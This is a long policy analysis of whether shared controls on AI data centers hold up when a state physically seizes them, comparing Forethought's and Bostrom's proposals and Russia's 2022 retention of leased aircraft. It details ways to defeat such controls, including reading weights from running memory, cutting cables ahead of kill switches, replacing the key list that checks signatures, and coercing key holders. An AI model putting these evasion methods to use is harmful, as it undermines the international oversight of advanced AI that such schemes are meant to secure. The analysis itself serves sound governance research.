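# Whether legal and cryptographic controls on AI survive physical seizure

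## Legal title, keys and physical custody

Advanced AI depends on compute, the specialized chips and data centers used to train AI models and run them for users. A finished model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a readable copy and enough compute can run it. Several proposals would divide control of this compute among a group of states or companies by giving each partner votes, contractual rights, a cryptographic key or a switch that stops the chips. An authorization scheme is any formal arrangement like these that specifies whose approval is needed before anyone may use an asset. But the chips sit in a particular building in one state's territory, and whoever guards that building has physical control of them. Long before AI data centers existed, owners of oil fields, aircraft and nuclear weapons faced the question of how much an authorization scheme protects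 them once the people holding the asset stop honoring it.

Suppose a Canadian company owns a data center in Norway that runs a model, and a treaty allows the model to run only with Japan's approval. Norwegian soldiers then enter the data center, send the staff home and lock the doors.

The Canadian company can go to court, in Norway or elsewhere, and may well win. It can also stop paying the electricity bill and refuse to send spare parts. Japan can withdraw its approval. This changes nothing in the building if the approval was a signature on a document, but it might affect the machines if the approval was a cryptographic key they need, depending on whether they already had the key when they were seized. Norway can do much more than either, since it can keep the machines running, copy what is on them, truck them away, switch them off or break them.

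Legal title, keys and custody usually go together, but here different parties hold them. The company still has legal title, the ownership that courts recognize. Japan still has its key. Norway has custody, which is physical possession together with the power to keep others away. Norway is therefore the custodian, and it is also the host state, the state on whose territory the asset stands. Seizure here means taking *or keeping* an asset against its authorization scheme, so a custodian that has held the building lawfully can later seize it without moving anything.

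Such splits are common. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and the true share may be higher because the researchers could not identify an operator for another 36% of the value. International law gives several states a claim to such a site at once, including the host state, the operator's home state and perhaps the state whose citizens' data are on the machines. Richardson and colleagues add that a claim does not amount to control, which depends on a government's power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

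*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to observe the system, make decisions and carry them out across chips, network and power supply. Physical custody doesn't guarantee operational sovereignty, since soldiers who seize the building hold it immediately but may not know how to run it.

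Some proposals deliberately separate title from custody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which owners would keep title to their AI chips and could still use them for permitted work, but the chips would have to be in facilities that meet monitoring and security requirements.

### What a seizer may want

A safeguard that works against one party seizing AI hardware can be useless against another. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) urges the United States to build its AI clusters at home and lists several dangers of building them in the Middle East. The host country could steal the model weights, or it could physically seize the data centers to build and run its own artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do nearly all the economically useful work that people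 do. It could also use the unspoken threat of either as leverage.

Someone who seizes a plant to use its output must keep the whole site running for as long as they want that output, which takes electricity, cooling, spare parts and people who understand the site. Someone who wants the model weights needs only one readable copy, and can then hand back the building and run the model on other chips.

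A seizer who only wants to deny others the use of the machines needs no keys or engineers, because cutting the power is enough. Locks don't prevent this, and they can make it easier, because losing any key that a machine requires stops the machine. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues give the example of a data center that needs five keys, kept in five places, to obtain its licenses. Physically destroying any one key ends all future licenses.

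So the power to use an asset differs from the power to deny it to others. Partners in a sharing scheme would mostly receive the power to deny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses chips that slow down or stop without ongoing approval, and compares handing out the approvals to distributing a veto, because a diverted chip is useless without them. *An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a variant that goes further. Each founding member would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its fraction at any time if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. Neither arrangement would give an excluded partner a working machine. In the Norwegian example, Japan could at most disable the data center from Tokyo.

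That may still be worth having, because, as Harack and colleagues point out, a state that would lose compute by leaving an agreement has a reason to stay, and its promise to stay is more believable. But this only works on a party that wants to use the compute, since a custodian who intends to shut the facility down loses nothing if someone else does so first.

### A stored file and a running machine

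Encryption makes a file unreadable without the right key. If the weights are encrypted on a disk in Norway and the key is in Japan, the soldiers can take the disk and copy it, but they can't read it. Harack and colleagues describe a version in which two parties each hold a key and every file that leaves the data center is encrypted with both. Neither party can read a copy alone, so it matters much less who makes copies. Encryption can therefore protect a stored secret even after the disk is seized, provided that the key really is elsewhere and nobody there hands it over.

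Data is routinely encrypted at rest on a disk and in transit over a network, but a model in use ordinarily needs its weights unencrypted, because a chip answers a question by multiplying the numbers in the question by the numbers in the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights in use are ordinarily readable in the host machine's memory and on the links between its chips. A sufficiently privileged party, including someone with physical access, can read them there.

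The timing of a seizure therefore matters. If the machines are off when the soldiers arrive, the key is still in Japan. If they are running, the key has already been used to decrypt the weights, and a readable copy is in memory somewhere in the building. Memory of this kind loses its contents without power, so a seizer who wants the weights needs to keep the electricity on, and an owner with a few minutes' warning can erase that copy by cutting it off. Harack and colleagues expect something similar in a jointly controlled data center, where each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device that can hold data.

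Engineers have tried to shrink the exposed area with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and on the links between chips and decrypts it only inside a protected environment in the processor. Before releasing a key, a distant party can also check which software the machine has loaded. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on eight recent Nvidia chips. Throughput fell by about 1 to 3% when running a model with well-configured software, and by 10 to 13% when training. They assumed the protection works and did not test it.

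There is good reason to doubt that confidential computing protects a machine against whoever has physical custody of it. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains that the processor decrypts data it reads from memory, works on the readable version, and encrypts the result on its way out. ANSSI notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. It advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their hosting company to find a host they trust or to buy and guard their own hardware. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, also states that the technique does not protect against all physical attacks and relies in part on the physical security of the data center, which is lost when an enemy captures the machine. *Mechanisms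 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Fully homomorphic encryption is the one real exception to the rule that a working machine needs readable data. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read, no matter who owns the building. Current systems, however, use it to protect the user rather than the model's owner. In *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a design for large models, the user's question stays encrypted but the server holds the weights in readable form, so anyone who seized the server would get the model. Encrypting the weights as well would mean multiplying one encrypted number by another, which takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by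 a readable one.

Even the existing version is slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took about 25 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 chips just to process a prompt of 130 tokens (word fragments) with a model of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Cerium had taken 43 seconds to process a prompt with a model of the same size, so the method is getting faster. If it became practical with encrypted weights too, a custodian could keep such a machine running and get only gibberish from it. For now, a key kept elsewhere can protect a file, but a machine in use has to contain its secrets and its working circuits.

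Keeping the weights secret is also not enough to control their use. Even if the protected environment works perfectly and the soldiers never see the weights, they may still be able to type questions into the running model and read the answers, unless the software inside also checks who is asking.

### Kill switches and expiring licenses

Distant partners have two basic ways to stop a machine they cannot reach. One is a kill switch, a stop command sent from outside. It works only if a cable or antenna can deliver the command and equipment in the building carries it out. A partner who acts in the first minutes of a seizure may be in time. After that, the custodian can defeat the switch by disconnecting the site, because the machine keeps running until it receives the command.

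With an expiring license, also called a dead man's switch, the machine stops unless somebody renews its permission to run, so disconnecting it works against the custodian rather than helping. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which each chip receives a finite budget of computation and needs a new license when it has used this up. The license can come over a network or on a physical medium, so an honest operator can keep a data center off the internet and still renew.

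A longer license protects an honest operator from outages but also gives a seizer more time to use the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a validity of days, so that an ordinary network failure does not stop the chips, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. If a license lasts a week of calendar time and soldiers seize the chips two days after a renewal, they can use them for five days. If the license counts computation instead, they can stretch those five days to fifty by running the chips at a tenth of full speed.

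Licensing still leaves the question of who holds the signing key. Anyone who steals the key can issue unlimited valid licenses, and anyone who destroys every copy disables the chips permanently. Harack and colleagues distinguish three places for the system that issues licenses. If the state that runs the chips hosts it, that state can leave an agreement and keep its hardware working. If the other side hosts it, the hardware stops when the state leaves and may be very hard to revive. The third option is to share control through a quorum key, which is divided among several parties so that a set number of them must act together to issue a license. In all three cases, the circuit that checks the license is inside the seized building, so the control depends on how well the chip resists tampering by whoever seized it.

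### Who might seize, and the claim under test

Aschenbrenner had in mind seizure by a foreign host state. Such a state has custody, police and courts, and it can change its law to make the seizure legal at home. The owner's own government could also seize the data centers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project led by the United States and warns that Washington might take full control of the data centers once AGI exists. A home government can give orders to the owner as well as to the guards, and perhaps to the chip designer. According to ANSSI, confidential computing is not meant to stop attackers with great power to coerce suppliers, because they may obtain the secret keys inside the processors.

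An invading army has force but little else, since the staff may flee and the supplier will probably stop responding. Local managers have passwords, know-how and the technicians' loyalty but no soldiers, so they can keep control only as long as the surrounding state allows it. These differences affect the ability to use the system far more than the ability to deny it to others, which all four parties have once they can reach the main breaker.

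An owner could post its own guards, as states do at their embassies. Harack and colleagues conclude that the host state can still take the site by force, and that every verification scheme must assume it might. Even without using force, the host can decide which people and equipment get in.

The claim under test is that formal controls bind only a custodian who chooses to be bound. In its strongest form, the claim covers technical controls as well as legal ones. Courts and officials enforce contracts and votes, but a custodian with enough soldiers can ignore them. A lock depends on circuits that the custodian physically holds and can attack with as many engineers and for as long as it likes. Sanctions, retaliation or the loss of future partners may still restrain the custodian, but these act on its interests and would have much the same effect if no formal controls existed.

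It is hard to dispute that legal title cannot stop a custodian who is willing to bear the consequences. Whether locks can is an open question. They would have worked if a custodian had an asset and wanted to use it, but could not because someone elsewhere withheld something it needed. The length of the delay would also matter. A month's delay might ruin the seizure of an AI model in the middle of a race, but would hardly trouble the new owner of an oil field.

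## Plans to share control of advanced AI through votes, split keys and kill switches

Two plans would give many countries a share in AGI, and both include safeguards in case the United States takes sole control. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill 2026), written for Forethought, proposes that a group of governments build AGI together. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) instead proposes leaving the work to one or more companies, probably American, and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them.

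### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and the last 23% would be for sale. Votes would be allocated according to equity, except that companies could buy shares but would get no votes.

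Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the vote and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that Washington is more likely to join if it runs the project day to day and other countries have a real say in only a few decisions.

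The draft treaty attached to the plan is weaker, because it drops the requirement for the founders' consent and keeps only the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23% that is for sale and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision alone. The United States can also block any major decision with its 52%, and the draft counts enforcing the agreement as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

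Half the compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. To guard against an American takeover of the data centers once AGI exists, Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries can access. It also proposes encrypting the weights, "if technically feasible", so that decrypting them requires six founding countries to act together.

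Forethought calls the plan a work in progress that it doesn't expect to continue, and says the specifics are almost certainly wrong. It concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. MacAskill has also become more hesitant about any international AGI project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems safe.

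### Bostrom's "Open Global Investment"

Bostrom regards the present situation as a rough version of his model, in which AGI companies would operate under ordinary corporate law and the host government's safety rules. Foreign governments, even rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

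Since a host might break such promises, Bostrom adds several barriers to expropriation. Holding companies abroad could own some of the intellectual property, an arrangement oil and mining companies use in unstable countries. The company could keep data centers and copies of the weights abroad, out of its home government's reach. Wide share ownership would give rich and influential people, at home and abroad, a personal reason to oppose a takeover. Bostrom also proposes what he calls a remote kill switch, which works like an expiring license. Each of M countries could hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the American data centers. The data centers would run only as long as at least N messages kept arriving.

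He doesn't claim to be highly confident in the model. He wants it worked out so that people can compare it with the alternatives, and he intends it for the period before full superintelligence.

### Votes and shares once the soldiers arrive

If the American government decides to take the project, the other founders can vote against it, but their votes will change nothing in the data center. Bostrom himself gives the closest precedent. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both agreed to end it. The bomb project succeeded on American soil, and in 1946 Congress cut the British off from technology they had helped develop. Britain then built its own weapons at great expense.

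Bostrom takes this as a reason to prefer property rights to treaties. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. But compensation is money, which a country that joined to have a say over AGI may not want. In another of Bostrom's cases, the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77 in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they have refused it ever since because they want the land.

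Some critics doubt that even the United States can credibly promise to respect investors' rights. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, gives Bostrom's reply that strong demand for American bonds implies that investors still trust such promises. This seems like weak evidence, because bond buyers are betting only that the government will repay ordinary debts, which it has good reason to do if it wants to borrow again. A government that believed it was about to control AGI might care much less about its future credit.

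Influential shareholders could matter more if they act before the seizure. Afterward, they would have little left except a complaint and perhaps some allies in Congress. A government could also divide them by compensating Americans generously and foreigners poorly, or by taking control of the machines but leaving everyone's dividends alone. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more exposed to seizure than defense contractors, since they may earn enormous profits while employing few people.

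A government can also shut foreigners out without entering a building. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A foreign shareholder would have lost access to both models even though it kept its shares.

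### Splitting a secret

The technical measures don't depend on the seizer's respect for law, so they are the harder test of the claim that formal controls restrain only people willing to obey them. Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing to split the key to the encrypted weights.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line whose height is 7 at position 0, with a slope picked at random, say 3. Canada receives the line's height at position 1, which is 10. Japan receives the height at position 2, which is 13, and Germany the height at position 3, which is 16. If Canada and Germany compare numbers, they see that the line rises by 6 over two positions, or 3 per position. Going back one position from Canada's 10 gives 7. Canada alone has a single point, and a line through one point can have any height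 at position 0. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing at all.)

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so to require six countries, the project would give each country a point on a curve that takes six points to determine. Each share is as long as the secret, so the project would encrypt the weights with a short key and split only the key. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a commenter suggested giving the founders encrypted chunks of the weights instead. That would be more fragile if each founder held a different chunk, because any founder could lock out the other eight by losing or withholding its chunk.

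Under the six-of-nine rule, any four founders can keep the weights locked by refusing, and the United States would need five partners to unlock them. In the simple form of the method, however, six shares must be combined on one machine to rebuild the key. Whoever controls that machine then has the whole key and no longer needs the partners.

### Nine countries and four messages

Bostrom's signed messages avoid that moment, since each country signs with its own key and the data center only counts the signatures. The difficulty is choosing how many signatures to require. In his example, no single country can halt the data centers, but any two thirds of the countries can.

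With nine countries, two thirds is six. The site has to stop if six countries stop sending and three messages still arrive, but it has to keep running if only five stop and four messages arrive, so the threshold N must be four. In general, M − N + 1 countries can halt the site, so raising N makes the site harder to run without consent but also lets fewer countries stop it.

| Messages the site needs, and so keys a seizer needs (of 9) | Countries that can halt the site together |
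|---|---|
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 |

A seizer could therefore run the site with four keys, obtained by consent or coercion, even though the rule sounds as if it requires a large majority. In Bostrom's version, foreign countries hold all the keys, so the United States would need four foreign ones. If the nine keyholders were instead the founding countries in Forethought's plan, the United States would already hold one key and need only three more, such as those of Britain, Canada and Australia.

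Forethought's rule for the weights is stricter, because six founders must agree to any action and four can block it. Applying the same rule to running the data centers would let any four founders stop a project in which the United States holds most of the equity. Washington might well refuse to join on those terms. A threshold of five has the technical advantage over four that two rival groups can never both have a quorum. With a threshold of four, the alliance could split into groups of four and five, and each could keep running the machines it held.

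### Weights that are already in use

The six-of-nine lock on the weights gives the least protection at the moment that most worries Forethought. Training produces the weights in readable form on the training chips, before anyone can encrypt the finished file. Half of those chips would be in the United States. If the project finishes AGI at an American site and the government seizes the site that week, a readable copy is already there, and the government doesn't need any partner's key share to use it.

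Waiting until the project has deployed the model doesn't help the partners either. Forethought wants the project to sell access to the model, so every site running it would hold readable weights in memory all day. The founders would have consented to this decryption in good faith, perhaps months before the seizure, and withdrawing their consent would not re-encrypt a copy that the seizer had saved to disk. The lock would still protect backups, shelved models and copies being sent between sites. The founders could also protect the newest model by keeping it off American soil, but then the project could not use half its compute for that model.

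The signed messages could stop the project's chips even after the weights have leaked. The seizer would then have to run the stolen copy on other chips, which is a serious obstacle only if the project has most of the good chips.

Forethought's kill switches are harder to judge because the plan doesn't specify how they work. If they are stop commands sent from abroad, a government that plans the seizure can cut the cables first. The plan also doesn't specify whether one founder could use a switch alone or several would have to agree. Letting one founder act alone would be quicker, but Washington would presumably refuse it.

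### Who looks after the lock

Something inside the data center has to receive the messages, check the signatures and stop the chips if too few arrive. To check the signatures, it needs a stored list of the nine countries' public keys, which are numbers used to check whether a signature is genuine. Anyone who can change the list can replace the nine keys with nine of their own and sign every message themselves, without having to coerce anybody.

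Bostrom does not discuss who would maintain this equipment. An American company would be the obvious candidate, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that remote disablement concentrates control in the few states that produce chips, above all the United States. In Bostrom's main example, the government that the lock should restrain would then have authority over the company that makes it, and could order an update that skips the check. The partners could insist that updates also need a quorum. They could also insist that the factory burn the key list permanently into the chip, but in that case nobody could replace a lost or stolen key. Whether chips can enforce such rules against their own maker is an engineering question, and the lock offers little protection if the seizer's engineers can alter it.

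Partners could at least watch for tampering before a seizure. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries jointly monitor the fences and entrances of data centers and everything that passes through them, which they think is feasible within two years. The monitoring is meant to prevent chip theft, but inspectors might also notice a crew arriving to replace the message-checking hardware. If soldiers threw the inspectors out, the partners would know to stop signing.

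### Coercing the key holders

A seizer only has to persuade the most pliable key holders. If the United States holds one key of nine and needs three more, it can offer access to AGI to the first three governments that sign and nothing to the others. Each ally then has a reason to sign quickly, because it gains nothing by refusing if three others agree. Washington could also threaten to withdraw military protection, on which those allies depend to varying degrees. A higher threshold makes this harder, because the seizer has to win over governments that are less dependent or more hostile.

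A government can protect itself from pressure by destroying its key, since nobody can force it to use a key that no longer exists. Under the four-message rule, the site would stop for good only after six of the nine founders had done this. Decrypting the weights takes six shares, so it would become impossible once four founders had destroyed theirs.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that countries outside a leading AGI project might themselves use coercion, gaining access to its weights by credibly threatening war or a cutoff of essential chipmaking components. The Netherlands and Japan have the leverage to threaten such a cutoff whether or not they hold a key. A cutoff would work slowly, however, because installed chips keep running without new chipmaking equipment.

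### Spreading the data centers abroad

Both plans put some of the hardware in other countries. Bostrom argues that Washington might be less tempted to confiscate a company if it knew it would fail to capture important assets overseas. Under Forethought's plan, a seizure by Washington would capture half the compute. Unlike the locks, which rely on circuits or signatures, this protection depends only on the hardware's location.

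Dispersing the data centers divides the chips, but any site that runs the whole model has a complete set of readable weights, so whoever seizes half the compute can still have all of the AGI. Each additional site is also another place where a host or a spy could copy the weights. Bostrom would disperse the data centers only "to the extent practicable from a security perspective."

Dispersing the data centers also gives every host country something to seize, which Bostrom counts in its favor. He lists this as one way other governments could influence an American company, as a last resort if the United States broke its side of the bargain. The United States could seize the data centers in Nevada only by risking those in Japan and Germany. But the sides are unequal, because eight founders would share the half that is abroad, or about 6% of the total each. They would have to act together to seize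 as much as the United States could.

In principle, hosts have no need to seize first, because a data center in Germany will still be in Germany the day after an American seizure. A host can wait and respond only if a breach occurs. This stops being true if Washington can disable the German site remotely. Forethought's kill switches would be available to all the founders, including the United States, so Washington could disconnect its own half and then switch off everyone else's. The hosts would have to pull out their cables just as quickly. Signed messages would protect the partners better. If no ally sided with Washington, the other eight could keep their own machines running while the American ones ran out of messages, assuming again that the lock held.

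A host could also seize its site for reasons unrelated to an American breach, such as a tax dispute or a change of government. It might not gain much. Richardson and colleagues conclude that building data centers locally does not guarantee a country digital sovereignty if foreign companies run them. An American operator could also call its engineers home. A host that only wants to punish Washington can turn off the power. The threat of seizure is therefore more credible as retaliation than as a way to acquire an AI program.

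These choices are hard to undo once the data centers are built. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments may become dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse, and asks which assets and workloads belong in which jurisdictions. A project could run older models abroad and keep its newest weights at a few well-guarded sites. The partners would then have valuable chips to withhold if Washington broke the agreement, without every host also having a copy of the best model to steal. But if those few sites were American, the partners would have only hardware to bargain with, while Washington would have the AGI itself.

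## The leased aircraft Russia kept in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying hundreds of planes leased from companies in Ireland, Dubai and elsewhere abroad. Sanctions soon forced many owners to ask for their planes back, but Russia kept most of them. The owners could not lock the planes remotely, so they had to rely on legal title, a treaty about repossessing aircraft, and the manufacturers' refusal to supply parts.

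### Leases, registers and a signature given in advance

Airlines often rent their planes for years at a time from a leasing company, the lessor. The lessor keeps title while the airline has custody. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), an English judgment on who must pay for the planes in Russia, describes the leases as fairly standardized. All of them required the airline to insure the plane. Leases like these also let the lessor end the lease and demand the plane back if the airline breaks the terms.

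Each airliner also has a nationality, which is that of the country that registers it and certifies that it is fit to fly. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation, a plane cannot validly be registered in two countries at once. Many of the planes in Russian service were registered in Bermuda or Ireland. This suited the lessors because officials in Bermuda, for example, have no particular reason to side with a Russian airline.

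Lessors could also use the Cape Town Convention of 2001, a treaty on expensive movable equipment with a separate protocol for aircraft. Russia joined it in 2011. If an airline defaults, the treaty entitles the lessor to take back the plane, remove it from its register and export it. An unwilling airline could delay this by refusing to sign the paperwork, so it signs an irrevocable deregistration and export request authorization (IDERA) at the start of the lease. The airline lodges the IDERA with the registry and can't withdraw it without the lessor's agreement.

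Suppose an Irish lessor uses an IDERA, which the airline signed in advance, to have Bermuda deregister a plane parked in Yekaterinburg. The lessor can do this even if the airline now objects. To leave Russia, the plane still needs a crew, fuel, customs clearance and permission to take off. Russia had promised in the treaty to assist with exports, but that promise depended on Russian officials, and the IDERA can't overcome their refusal.

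### From sanctions to an export ban

The United States tightened its export controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Union banned the supply of aircraft to Russia from 26 February and gave lessors until 28 March to wind down existing leases. Britain's ban of 1 March had no grace period. The lessors therefore had to end their leases even if the airlines were paying rent on time.

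On 26 February AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked more than a dozen Russian airlines to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland. For some airlines this would have meant closing down. S7, the largest private airline in Russia, leased 84 of its 108 planes from American, British and EU lessors, and Ural Airlines leased 50 of its 53. The state-controlled Aeroflot was less exposed. It leased 29 of its 183 planes from these lessors and another 58 from lessors in other foreign countries.

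The same day, the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, who had run Aeroflot until 2020, met the airlines in Moscow. On 27 February, news outlets reported the prosecutor general's warning that helping a foreign state or organization against Russia's security could count as treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Any airline executive who had received a letter from the lessor AerCap presumably noticed the warning.

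Russia's aviation regulator first acted by telegram. On 3 March it recommended that airlines not suspend flights without its confirmation, even if a foreign registry had annulled a plane's airworthiness certificate. On 4 March its regional offices told airlines to apply for Russian registration, and the regulator ordered special control over access to the planes' technical records. A plane without its maintenance history is worth much less to a later buyer. On 5 March the regulator recommended that airlines stop flying foreign-registered leased planes abroad, because foreign authorities might detain them. The telegrams had doubtful legal force. According to a specialist news channel, the transport ministry's own lawyers had written that the telegrams were not regulatory acts.

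Within days, Russia changed its rules to keep the planes in the country and flying. A government resolution banned the export of aircraft and engines from 10 March. On 12 March, Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of planes operating in Russia, so they could no longer legally fly. Two days later, President Putin signed a law that let the Russian regulator issue its own certificates to the same planes. Another resolution, in force from 23 March, let airlines put planes on the Russian register without the lessor's consent or proof that the old registry had released them. By then, removing a lessor's planes from Bermuda's register would have had no effect in Russia.

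The export ban exempted vehicles in international service, so leased planes could in theory still leave the country. In May the government removed the exemption for planes going back to lessors in "unfriendly" states.

Russian officials gave inconsistent accounts. On 22 March 2022 Savelyev told a parliamentary committee that the West would not service the planes because "we took someone else's property." In June he denied having seized anything. He said the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into special accounts at the central bank, and that sanctions stopped them from paying in foreign currency. Putin argued that the lessors had no right to take the planes back before the contracts ended. A custodian can break an authorization scheme and still claim to be the one following it, particularly if the other side acted first, as the lessors did here because sanctions left them no choice.

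### The planes that got away

Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) reports that Russian airlines had 515 leased planes when the sanctions began. After seizures abroad, returns and purchases, 407 remained. Other counts are higher. A Russian government plan from June 2022 put the number leased from foreign lessors at about 700, and Savelyev said almost 800 planes had been moved to the Russian register. The larger figures probably include planes from lessors outside the sanctioning countries and planes that Russian companies owned but had registered abroad.

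Savelyev said in 2022 that Russia had lost 78 planes to detention abroad, and in 2023 he put the number at 75. About a quarter of the 75 had been abroad for maintenance checks. AerCap, for instance, ended the lease on a plane undergoing maintenance in Taiwan and recovered it. On 2 March 2022 it sent termination notices for a group of planes outside Russia and got twelve of them back.

Having a plane abroad helped a lessor only if the local authorities cooperated. Turkey stopped a plane that the charter airline Nordwind had left there before the invasion. The Dominican Republic let two of AerCap's planes depart. One of these, leased to the charter airline Azur, flew back to Russia and left again for Egypt on 7 March, and AerCap eventually recovered it. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, another lessor, did not recover a plane when Nordwind flew it to Hong Kong on 8 March. The plane was back in Russia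 by 10 March, the day the export ban began.

At least seven planes left Russia between 3 and 8 March and never went back. All seven were in the fleets of Nordwind, Azur and the Royal Flight group, which Butcher classes as private charter airlines with strong Turkish connections. Airlines whose owners had hotels, tour companies or partners abroad perhaps had more to lose from a quarrel with foreign lessors, or more reason to be flying to Turkey and Egypt that week. Either way, what the airlines wanted mattered for a few days, but hardly at all after 10 March.

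The clearest exception came later, when S7 returned two Boeing 737 MAX 8 jets. Russia did not allow that model to fly, and the two jets had stood idle for years, but it still took eight months to get permission to return them. Tatiana Fileva, whose family owns S7, told the Russian edition of Forbes that airlines had no say in which planes left the country.

### Whether a plane that still flies is lost

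The lessors then turned to their insurers, who had several reasons for not paying. The five-month trial in London covered 147 aircraft, 116 of them AerCap's, and 16 separate engines. Dubai Aerospace had recovered three of the 147 aircraft. A press summary of the judgment, the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), gives the insured value as over $4.5 billion. Some news reports gave the original value as $4.7 billion, which may be a total from before the trial that included the planes of a lessor that settled during it.

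Mr Justice Butcher rejected some insurers' argument that, because the planes were undamaged and the airlines were using them, nobody had lost anything. According to Clifford Chance's *Lessors Succeed in Russian Aviation Insurance Claims* (2025), from the law firm that represented Dubai Aerospace, he asked whether the owner had more likely than not lost possession for good. Under this test, an undamaged plane that carries passengers every day can be a total loss to its owner.

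It was harder to establish who had caused the loss. Each lessor had "war risks" cover, which paid for a list of causes that included seizure or detention by a government, and "all risks" cover, which paid for everything else. The all-risks insurers were liable if the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons, and the war-risks insurers were liable if the Russian government had kept them. AerCap preferred to blame the airlines, because its war-risks cover was capped at $1.2 billion and its all-risks cover was not.

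There was plenty of evidence against AerCap on this. At a televised event in February 2023 for the centenary of Russian civil aviation, Savelyev thanked Putin for the decision to keep the planes in Russia, and Putin replied that it was Savelyev who had kept them. Butcher ruled that the export ban caused the loss on 10 March 2022 and that the war-risks insurers had to pay. Clifford Chance adds that insurers had cancelled some war-risks cover, which ended shortly before that date. The lessors affected could still recover, because the planes had already come under government pressure on 26 February and 5 March.

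Most of the money at stake depended on "contingent" cover, which protects a lessor when the airline's own insurance fails to pay. The insurers calculated that $100 million of contingent war-risks cover would have cost AerCap $1,868 for a year, while insurance specifically against being unable to repossess a plane would have cost $900,000. They argued that lessors who had not bought the more expensive insurance could not claim its benefits under the cheaper cover. Butcher ruled for the lessors, but the insurers had clearly not set a $1,868 premium to cover the loss of a whole country's leased fleet. The owner of a data center abroad probably shouldn't expect to buy protection against seizure at that price.

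### The payments and the appeals

AerCap had initially claimed $3.4 billion. Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025) reports that settlements reduced this to around $2 billion. The court awarded it just over $1 billion. Dubai Aerospace and the other lessors had smaller claims. The main payments so far are these:

| Who paid | Amount | Position in 2026 |
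|---|---|---|
| Russian side, to AerCap, in six settlements in 2023 | $1.3 billion | Settled |
| Russian side, to Dubai Aerospace, for planes leased to Aeroflot, 2023 | $119 million | Settled |
| War-risks insurers, to AerCap, under the 2025 judgment | Just over $1 billion | Under appeal |
| War-risks insurers, in interest on the judgment | About $240 million | Court of Appeal refused a separate appeal on interest |
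| A Russian airline and its insurer, to AerCap, early 2026 | $28 million for two planes | Settled |

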